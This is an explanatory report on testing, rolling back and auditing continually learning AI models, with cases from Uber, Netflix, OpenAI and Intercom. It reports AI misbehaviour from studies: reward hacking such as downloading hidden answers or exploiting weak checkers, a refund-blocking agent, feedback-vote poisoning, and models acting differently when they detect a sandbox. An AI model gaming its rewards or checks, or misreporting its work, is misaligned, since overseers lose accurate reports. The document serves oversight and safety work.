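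Uber retrains many of its prediction models daily or weekly, and Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes two ways to test new versions. Backtesting runs a new model on past data and can reveal declines in performance that overall averages hide. Shadow testing sends live requests to both the current and new models, and records the new model's outputs without showing them to users. In 2025, more than 75% of Uber's critical online uses of machine learning had shadow tests. Shadow testing suits a model that predicts when a car will arrive, because engineers can compare the prediction with the actual arrival. They learn much less from shadow testing a sales agent, because customers can't react to messages they never see.

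A model that does well on tests before an update may still behave badly after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a small Llama model with a hidden weakness. After a single update on harmless data, its safety scores fell sharply, and they were still well below the original level after hundreds of updates. The model had learned this weakness in training, so the experiment doesn't show how common such weaknesses are, but it gives companies a reason to test the updated checkpoint itself, even if the new data look harmless.

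An agent's memory needs testing too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent built up notes on strategies from its past work while its weights stayed fixed. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Testing the same weights with an empty memory would have missed both changes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested household agents after every 20 steps of learning. Although every memory came from a harmless task, attacks became much more successful early on, and no agent returned to its original level of safety. Testing should therefore probably be most frequent soon after an agent starts learning.

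### Releasing to a few users first

Because some faults appear only in live use, engineers often run a canary test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version while a comparable group keeps the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two such tests at Netflix. In one, the new version of the app made videos slower to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped some videos from playing at all, and the test detected it after about 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

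The older method relied on statistical tests that are valid only if engineers check the results once. Engineers want to check more often, but each check gives random variation another chance to look like a fault. A sequential test sets a stricter standard, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often engineers check. That limit applies to each release separately, so a company with a 1% limit and 134 releases in 28 days should still expect up to one or two false alarms.

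Lindon and colleagues also compare whole distributions instead of averages. Suppose that every video used to start after 1 second. With the new version, 99% start after 0.9 seconds and 1% after 10.9 seconds. The average is still 1 second, so comparing averages would miss the long delay in 1% of viewings.

An automatic stop rule acts on such a test without waiting for a person. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes one at Uber that stops expanding a release and alerts the developer if an important measure gets worse. For machine-learning models, Uber's system can also return to the last version known to be good when error rates, response times or processor load pass a threshold. A flattering chatbot would not trigger this rollback, since flattery causes no errors and the chatbot may respond just as fast. Uber wants to add behavioural measures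 for AI agents, such as whether they comply with policy.

For a model that learns continually, the rule also has to pause the learning. If it only blocks one checkpoint, the same reward and data will probably produce a similar one five hours later.

### Small losses that add up

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes how Spotify's experimentation team combines guardrail metrics with success metrics. A change should ship only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes. A guardrail usually passes only if the data show that the metric has not fallen by more than a set margin.

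Schultzberg points out that adding guardrails blocks more good changes. If each of ten independent guardrails wrongly rejects 5% of harmless updates, only about 60% of those updates will pass all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A team that wants frequent updates will therefore be tempted to use fewer guardrails or wider margins.

Wide margins are more dangerous when updates are frequent. If each of 134 updates lowers a guardrail metric by 0.1%, the most the margin allows, the metric will fall by about 12.5% even though every update passed. Lindon and colleagues report a similar concern at Netflix about small declines that accumulate.

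The remedy is to compare each update with a frozen reference model, a version that passed a full evaluation and receives no further training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to compare a model with an earlier version. Testers ask both versions the same questions, and another AI model judges the answers. They first compare two samples from a single version to measure how much the results vary by chance. The instrument measures several tendencies separately, such as refusing dangerous requests and accepting shutdown. A single overall score would have missed one of the changes the instrument detected, because that change affected only some of the tendencies.

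The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a cap on drift, but nobody knows how much drift is safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the idea of a safety basin, the region of weights around a tested model in which it stays safe. Earlier research found that these basins have sharp edges, so a model could pass its safety tests until it is close to the edge and then fail them after one more update.

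The paper's measure gives some warning. It shifts the model's weights in 100 random directions, tests safety after each shift and averages the results. If the average is lower than it was for the original model, there is less room for error, even if the current version still passes. A cap on this decline would be better than a cap on distance alone, but random directions may miss the direction the reward is pushing the model. The measure also takes at least 100 rounds of safety tests, which would be a lot to fit into five hours.

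### Harm that an average hides

Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 21% among 2% of users and leaves it at 1% for everyone else. If all users chat equally often, the overall rate becomes

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 21% = 1.4%.

Reviewers who read 1,000 random chats from each version would expect about 10 harmful replies before the update and 14 after it, a difference that chance alone often produces. They would need to read about 11,600 chats from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they could sample only from the affected group, where the expected number rises from 10 to 210 harmful replies per 1,000 chats, about 40 chats from each version would be enough.

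Nobody knows who belongs to the affected group, so a company can start by reviewing a larger share of chats from groups it has reason to worry about, such as people who chat for many hours a day, mention a crisis or complain. It can also break down results by every setting it records.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how well breaking results down by user group can work. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and other creatures unusually often. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times the rate per response for everyone else. However, goblin mentions are harmless and easy to search for, and the company already had a label for this group, which it does not have for people who are easily led.

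Reviewers can find some unknown groups by sending the same messages to the current model and the frozen reference and reading the chats where the replies differ most. In the example, newly harmful replies make up 0.4% of all chats. If the two versions differ substantially in 5% of chats, and these include all the newly harmful ones, reviewers will find about 80 harmful replies per 1,000 chats they read, compared with 4 in a random sample. The method works less well as beneficial changes make the two versions differ more. It also compares only single replies, because the user's next message would depend on which reply they had read.

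Another approach is metamorphic testing, which changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks that it doesn't. Chan lists it among methods that might still work for models that keep learning, but says nobody has applied it to them yet. Testers could take a chat about gambling, change only the notes on the user's age, job or favourite colour, and check whether the advice changes. This could have exposed the model that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red. Testers would have to try a great many details, but a program can do that without knowing in advance which one matters.

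A program that compares thousands of groups will flag some by chance. The company can use half of its data to flag groups and the other half to check them. Looking for vulnerable people also means inferring sensitive facts about them, so the company needs to strictly limit access to the results.

### Long-term holdout groups

Some harm takes longer to appear than any canary test lasts. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners on the music service Pandora. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard different amounts of advertising, while a control group of 10% heard the usual amount. Everyone stayed in the same group for 21 months. Over the whole period, listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long test would have suggested. Estimates from ordinary listening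 records were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong, so a company can't easily replace such an experiment with its existing logs.

A difference after several months can have two causes. The new version may produce different behaviour today, or it may have changed people's habits. Google's search advertising team found a way to separate them, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Applied to a chatbot, it would work like this:

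1. For three months, one random group uses the version that keeps learning and another uses a frozen version.
2. Both groups then get the same version.
3. If the first group still chats for longer, the difference comes from what those people experienced earlier.

To avoid waiting until the end of the experiment, Google also gave the new version for a single day to people who normally had the old one, choosing a fresh random sample each day. These people and the long-term group saw the same version that day, so differences in their behavior showed how habits were changing. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

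Platforms also use holdout groups to measure many changes together. According to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook's testing platform has a group that gets none of the changes under test, which lets the company measure their combined effect over a long period. For a continually trained model, a holdout group can show whether a series of 134 versions has left users better or worse off overall, though not which version was responsible. Cursor's description of its training does not mention such a group.

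Long experiments can also be reassuring. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared Facebook users with and without ads in a nine-year experiment. In a sample of 53,083 people, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued Facebook.

But long experiments have their own weaknesses. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) describes problems with unstable cookies and survivorship bias. Cookies are small files that websites use to recognise browsers, and someone who deletes them may end up in a different group. Survivorship bias can arise if a chatbot drives away the users it has harmed, because the average over those who remain may then improve. A company should therefore count everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who left. People in the holdout group also miss real improvements, which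 is a good reason to keep it small and to move everyone out of it for a serious security fix.

### Forecasting where a model is heading

All these checks test versions that already exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues also think that testing after every change is infeasible, and they propose evaluating trajectories, or how a system's abilities and tendencies change as it learns.

Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system in sandboxes, controlled settings where they can learn over many sessions. Some copies would follow the evaluators' script, some would talk to simulated users who respond to what the system does, and others would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, run tests and record the results. This would show what kinds of behaviour the system can develop, including under attack.

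The recorded paths would also be used to train a monitor. The monitor would forecast the system's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming experiences, and estimate how certain the forecast is. If it predicted that a customer-service agent would soon start hiding failed bookings, engineers could pause learning before the agent misled any customers.

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that this may fail because learning systems could be chaotic, like the weather, with tiny differences in experience growing into large differences in behaviour. If such a difference doubled every day, measuring the system's state a thousand times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about ten days.

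A system may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it tends to settle into and rarely leaves. Sandbox runs can reveal a harmful attractor, but they cannot rule one out, however many end well. If 300 typical runs all end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 people if a million users each had their own learning copy. Attackers can also search for the rare inputs that lead to a bad attractor, and a capable model may behave differently once it detects that it is in a sandbox.

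Developers might reduce these problems by choosing learning methods whose behaviour is easier to predict. A system could stop accumulating experience once forecasts of its behaviour are no longer reliable, and circuit-breakers could pause or reverse learning if the system moved towards untested behaviour. These are still proposals, and the closest existing work is small in scale, such as a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts within one session.

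### Choosing a version to go back to

Restoring old weights is the easy part of a rollback. If the agent keeps a memory, engineers also need a copy of it from before the fault, because notes the faulty version wrote could bring the behaviour back. They also need the reward code in use at the time of the fault, so they can find out whether it was the cause. If it was, a restored model that keeps learning from the same reward will probably develop the fault again.

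Engineers also need data lineage, a record of which model version produced each training example and which reward scored it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that had favoured creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified that reward as the cause of the goblin habit, and its training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but a word search can't find flattery or subtle steering, so engineers would have to remove examples according to which version had written them.

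The previous version is often the wrong one to restore because it may have the same fault. OpenAI's March version of GPT-4o, for example, was already too flattering. With updates every five hours, a fault that takes weeks to notice will be present in dozens of checkpoints. Those checkpoints all passed the existing tests, so engineers first need a new test that detects the fault. They can then run it on the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeat. If the fault never disappears once it has appeared, running the test eight times is enough to find the first faulty version among 134 checkpoints.

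A gradual fault has no clear beginning, so engineers must decide how much of it to accept when they choose a checkpoint to restore. Restoring an older one is safer but discards more useful learning. They can recover some of that learning by retraining the checkpoint on later data, leaving out examples from faulty versions. The result is a new model and needs a full evaluation.

Uber documents automatic rollback to an earlier model version, and OpenAI has rolled back a model manually. Cursor describes changing Composer's reward when the model learned unwanted behaviors, but doesn't describe returning to an older checkpoint. Restoring weights, memory, reward and data together is still only a proposal for language models that learn continually.

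### What a rollback cannot undo

Users' habits can take weeks or months to return to normal after a rollback. Kohavi et al. (2012) followed users of Microsoft's search engine Bing after a 47-day experiment that had changed how often they used the site, and the effect took about three weeks to fade. In another experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and they had not fully recovered three months after the experiment ended.

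Refunds can repair only some of the harm a model causes before it is rolled back. A shop can refund customers who bought because of a misleading message if it recorded which version each of them saw, but a refund won't restore a holiday that someone missed because a chatbot falsely claimed to have booked the flight. A company that rolls back a harmful version should also tell the people affected, since some may still be acting on that version's advice.

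Competitors may also have adapted to the model's behavior. If a seller's pricing algorithm has pushed prices up from $4 to $6, restoring an earlier version changes only that seller's algorithm. A rival's algorithm that has learned from weeks of high prices may keep charging $6 for some time, or respond to the seller's sudden price cut with a price war.

Users' changed habits also affect the data the restored model learns from. If those habits take three weeks to fade, a model that updates every five hours will be updated about 100 times while users are still partly reacting to the faulty version. A company could pause learning for those weeks, or learn from the holdout group, whose members never used the faulty version.

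## Auditing the reward

Rolling back a model leaves the faulty reward it learned from in place. A reward audit checks whether the reward, as the company's software actually computes it, favours the intended behaviour.

An auditor cannot tell from the training logs alone whether the rewards were correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for rewards that come from an automatic checker. The log of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. The auditor needs information from outside the log, such as a bank record, a later refund or an expert's opinion.

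### From event to number

At the shop with two messages, a visitor sees message B on Monday and buys the $40 product five minutes later. The software logs the sale, matches it to message B and adds 1 to that message's successes. Nine days later the customer gets a refund, but the count stays the same. An auditor would check five steps.

| Step | Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The log contains something that never happened, or credits the wrong message | Make test purchases, and compare the log with payment records |
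| Dropping | Discarded records hide failures | Recalculate the reward with the discarded records included |
| Late outcomes | The software fixes the reward before refunds, complaints and cancellations arrive | Compare rewards with outcomes 30 or 90 days later |
| Weighting | One signal outweighs the others by accident | Change one weight and watch the other measures |
| Faking | Bots or organised users supply the feedback | Leave out suspicious accounts and recalculate |

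Logs can be wrong even when the customer seems happy. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, can issue refunds. In an October 2026 forum discussion, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, one participant noted that a customer may leave satisfied after reading that a refund is on its way, whether or not it went through. They suggested checking such conversations against the billing database.

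Dropping let Composer escape penalties for broken tool calls, as Jackson and colleagues found.

Faking feedback does not require special access. An attacker can ask a chatbot to flip a coin and give either a true or a false answer, then press thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred such interactions could plant invented facts, fake financial news or insecure coding habits in a small model trained on the votes. In one experiment, the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. But the paper cites research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A company can limit how much any account contributes and look for many votes on nearly identical prompts. Bots can also fake an advertiser's conversions.

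### Outcomes that escape scoring

An auditor can list every way an interaction might end and the reward for each. If a bad ending gets as much reward as a good one, training may push the agent towards it.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward scored replies on citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether they contained an answer. During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

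The model had mostly stopped answering. The share of its replies that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. It got about two thirds of the remaining answers right, so it may not have become worse at law, though there were only about 35 of them. The reward favoured replies longer than the 256-token limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so many replies were cut off before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself. Counting unanswered questions would have exposed the problem in either case.

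They also propose a running measure called the regret gap:

gap = rise in reward − α × rise in true score

Here α converts one scale to the other and is estimated from the first tenth of training. The gap ended at about 1.1, so the reward had risen about 1.1 points more than the true score could account for. This measure assumes that the reward was sound at the start, and it requires someone to keep measuring the true score.

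An auditor shouldn't rely on the weights as written. Another of their scores gave citations a weight of 0.40 and length only 0.25, yet it measured almost entirely length, because replies contain far more words than citations and because of how the formula scaled the counts.

### Reading the highest-rewarded outputs

Developers usually grade a reward model by how often it ranks two outputs correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful in training, so ranking accuracy is a weak measure of a reward model's quality. Errors among the highest-rewarded outputs matter more than other errors.

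Suppose a chatbot drafts *N* replies and shows the one with the highest reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this formula for the average quality of the chosen reply:

*V*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

*Q*(*u*) is the true quality of replies whose reward is higher than that of a share *u* of all drafts. If the reply with the highest reward is chosen from 64 drafts, the chance that it comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, but a reviewer who reads 100 random drafts will see only about one from that group. Training also pushes a model towards high-reward outputs, and *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from a mathematical model that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the reward for those outputs.

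In one of Gui's experiments, a reward model scored answers to maths problems without seeing the questions. Its accuracy was highest when it chose among 4 answers and 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 256. Accuracy did not decline this way when the same model could see the questions. In a wider set of public data, these failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. A company that runs this test is therefore more likely to find no problem than to find one, but an average score would hide the exceptions.

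Independent reviews can also improve training. Moya and colleagues taught a small language model to replace digits by rule, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used the true verdict on a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. Those verdicts contained no mistakes and the cheat was easy to recognise, so a company with human reviewers should expect a smaller improvement.

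Companies will want software to do some of this reading. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models often missed cheating when the user in the transcript seemed to agree with what the agent had done. A transcript may also leave out the evidence. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that got full marks for grouping a telephone company's records, one by working from the data and the other by downloading the hidden answers. Across the runs the researchers examined, a detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate at identifying cheating, while their own system, which also recorded what went into each score, was 96% accurate. Auditors should therefore ask for records of what went into each score as well as the transcripts.

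### Which flaw a model will find first

A reward may have more flaws than a company can fix at once. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) ranks them by exposure, which is how often the model already produces a trick multiplied by how often the scorer accepts it. Suppose the model uses one trick in 2% of its outputs and the scorer accepts it 61% of the time, while a second trick appears in 0.5% of outputs and is accepted 90% of the time. A batch of 256 outputs will contain about three rewarded uses of the first and one of the second, so the first should spread sooner even though its acceptance rate is lower.

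In all 12 of the main training runs where a model learned a trick, it first learned the one with the highest exposure. Ranking tricks by the scorer's error rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in only six of those runs. The researchers had to plant the tricks, such as replying with a single bracket, because the original model almost never produced them. In several runs, a different trick later replaced the first. A company that updates its model every few hours would therefore need to keep recalculating exposure, since each update changes what the model tends to do.

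Other tools help find candidates for this list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of replies to identify six possible exploits in one reward model, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to search for flaws and another to detect when the first is exploiting them.

### Changing one part of the reward

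Engineers can learn what a signal does by training copies of a model that each give the signal a different weight, as Meta did with hearts. They should run the same test when they fix a known flaw.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty for long replies. The average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that caveats make replies longer, so the penalty discourages them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a company that tested only those would have considered the penalty a success.

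Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of old replies cannot always distinguish a real fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the retrained model writes different replies. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the retrained model's output. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

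Earlier research by Gao and others found that as training moves a model away from its starting point, true quality first rises and then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the possible gain to the amount of feedback:

gain ∝ √min(log *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons between outputs that the reward model learned from, and *K* measures how far the trained model has moved. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, moving further stops helping and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so a thousand times as much feedback allows only twice the movement and about 41% more gain.

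The experiments used a large reward model in place of people and collected all the comparisons in advance. An agent that learns continually gets feedback on its new behaviour, which should help. But if the company measures *K* from the previous update instead of a fixed version, it could pass the limit without noticing.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI audited a reward after the fact when it investigated why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, the company checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

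The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the investigators noticed how many of the mentions were in responses to users of the "Nerdy" personality. The written instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit. To see whether training was adding to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs for the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI's post does not give the size of the difference in scores.

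OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. Playful replies earned more reward, and some of them mentioned goblins, so the model began mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. The examples for GPT-5.5 also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the case as evidence that training one trait can change another.

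OpenAI removed the personality and its reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data, though the filtering came too late for GPT-5.5. Other companies could use the same comparison before training. To check whether a reward favors flattery, they could collect several replies to each prompt, have reviewers mark the flattering ones, and see whether those score higher. Someone still has to suspect the trait first, as a researcher did in this case after noticing a few mentions of goblins.

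### The shop's audit

The shop's auditors have records of 1,000 visitors for each message. The current reward ignores the 19 refunds among the 110 purchases. An independent reviewer compares the highest-rewarded message with the product and finds that this message is the misleading one.

The auditors next subtract a penalty *w* for each refund. Message A then scores 50 − *w* and message B scores 60 − 18*w*. A scores higher only if *w* is above 10/17, or about 0.59, so the misleading message would still score higher with a penalty of half a sale.

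A full penalty of 1 gives A 49 points and B 42, but if the agent also handled refund requests, the penalty could lead it to block some of them. Blocking half would raise B's score to 51 and A's to 49.5, putting B ahead again. The corrected reward should therefore count all refund requests, including those the shop turns down.

The auditors also look for groups in which the reward and the benefit diverge. In this invented example, half of message B's visitors use phones, where the page hides the full product description. Phone visitors buy twice as often as computer visitors, and phone buyers ask for refunds four times as often as computer buyers. The auditors should check whether this pattern holds among new customers.

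| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reward audited | 1 for a purchase, 0 otherwise |
| Intended aim | Sales that customers are glad to have made |
| Outcomes that escape scoring | All 19 refunds |
| Independent review | Message B overstates what the product does |
| Delayed outcomes after 14 days | Refund rate of 2% for A and 30% for B; 49 and 42 sales kept |
| Change of one weight | A wins only if a refund costs more than 0.59 of a sale |
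| Groups | With B, 16 of 40 phone buyers got refunds, against 2 of 20 on computers |
| Bots and coordinated feedback | One card made three of B's purchases and got refunds for all of them; without these, B still has 42 kept sales |
| Corrected reward | 1 for a purchase with no refund request within 14 days, 0 otherwise |
| Still missed | Disappointed buyers who never ask for a refund, problems that appear after 14 days, visitors who lose trust in the shop |
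| Next audit | After any change to the messages, the refund rules or the reward |

The difference in refund rates is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 49 and 42 kept sales could easily be. The shop would need about 14,000 visitors per message for an 80% chance of confirming the difference in kept sales.

Waiting 14 days for every reward would slow the agent down. The shop could instead give each purchase a provisional reward, 0.98 for A and 0.70 for B, based on the message's refund rate so far, and correct it later. A new message has no refund history, so the shop should show it to only a few visitors for the first two weeks. To learn about buyers who never complain, the shop could ask a random sample of them a month after they buy whether the message was accurate.

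### When the metric is also the income

The shop has a good reason to correct its reward, because refunds cost it money. A company that earns money from the faulty measure has less reason to look for the fault. Intercom's customers pay 99 cents for each case that Fin resolves, according to Stripe, which handles the billing. Intercom's *Fin pricing* counts a case as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so the total can include cases where the customer gave up.

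Intercom also judges its own language model by resolution rate. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports a rate of 73.1% for that model, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Judging the model this way does not mean Intercom trains it on resolutions. But Fin handles more than two million conversations a week, so wrongly counting 2% of them as resolved would bring Intercom about $40,000 a week.

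Businesses that use Fin can check its count of resolved cases because they have the conversations and the billing records. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed one month's 40 cases, of which Fin had marked 16 as resolved. By then, Intercom had stopped charging for cases in which the customer wrote back later. People who use a chatbot or a social network can check only their own conversations or feed, and they have no access to the reward.

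The engineers who wrote the reward know it best, but their success may depend on the number it produces, so a team that reports to someone outside the product's management could run the routine tests. Where the metric is also the company's income, an outside auditor should repeat those tests, choose its own samples and publish at least a summary. Paying the auditor through a regulator or a group of customers would make it more independent than Guidehouse, the auditor that Meta proposed and paid.

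Outside auditors would need the reward code and its change history, the rules for discarding data, and each signal's weight. They would also need the highest-rewarded outputs, the late outcomes, and permission to send test events through the live system. To calculate exposure as Lyu and colleagues do, they would have to run the model and the scorer. Companies could reasonably object to publishing all this, because it would help people game the reward and could reveal users' private conversations. Giving auditors confidential access would largely avoid both problems.

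No law now in force appears to require an audit of the reward itself. The closest is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems and to pay for an independent audit each year. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how the algorithms work. But the audits check whether the platform complies with the Act, which does not specifically require anyone to compare the reward with what users gain. The AI Act's rule on feedback loops does not apply yet, and Meta's settlement set limits on who saw its housing ads without examining what the system was optimising. For now, a business that pays per resolution could negotiate a right to audit in its contract, but individual users lack that bargaining power.
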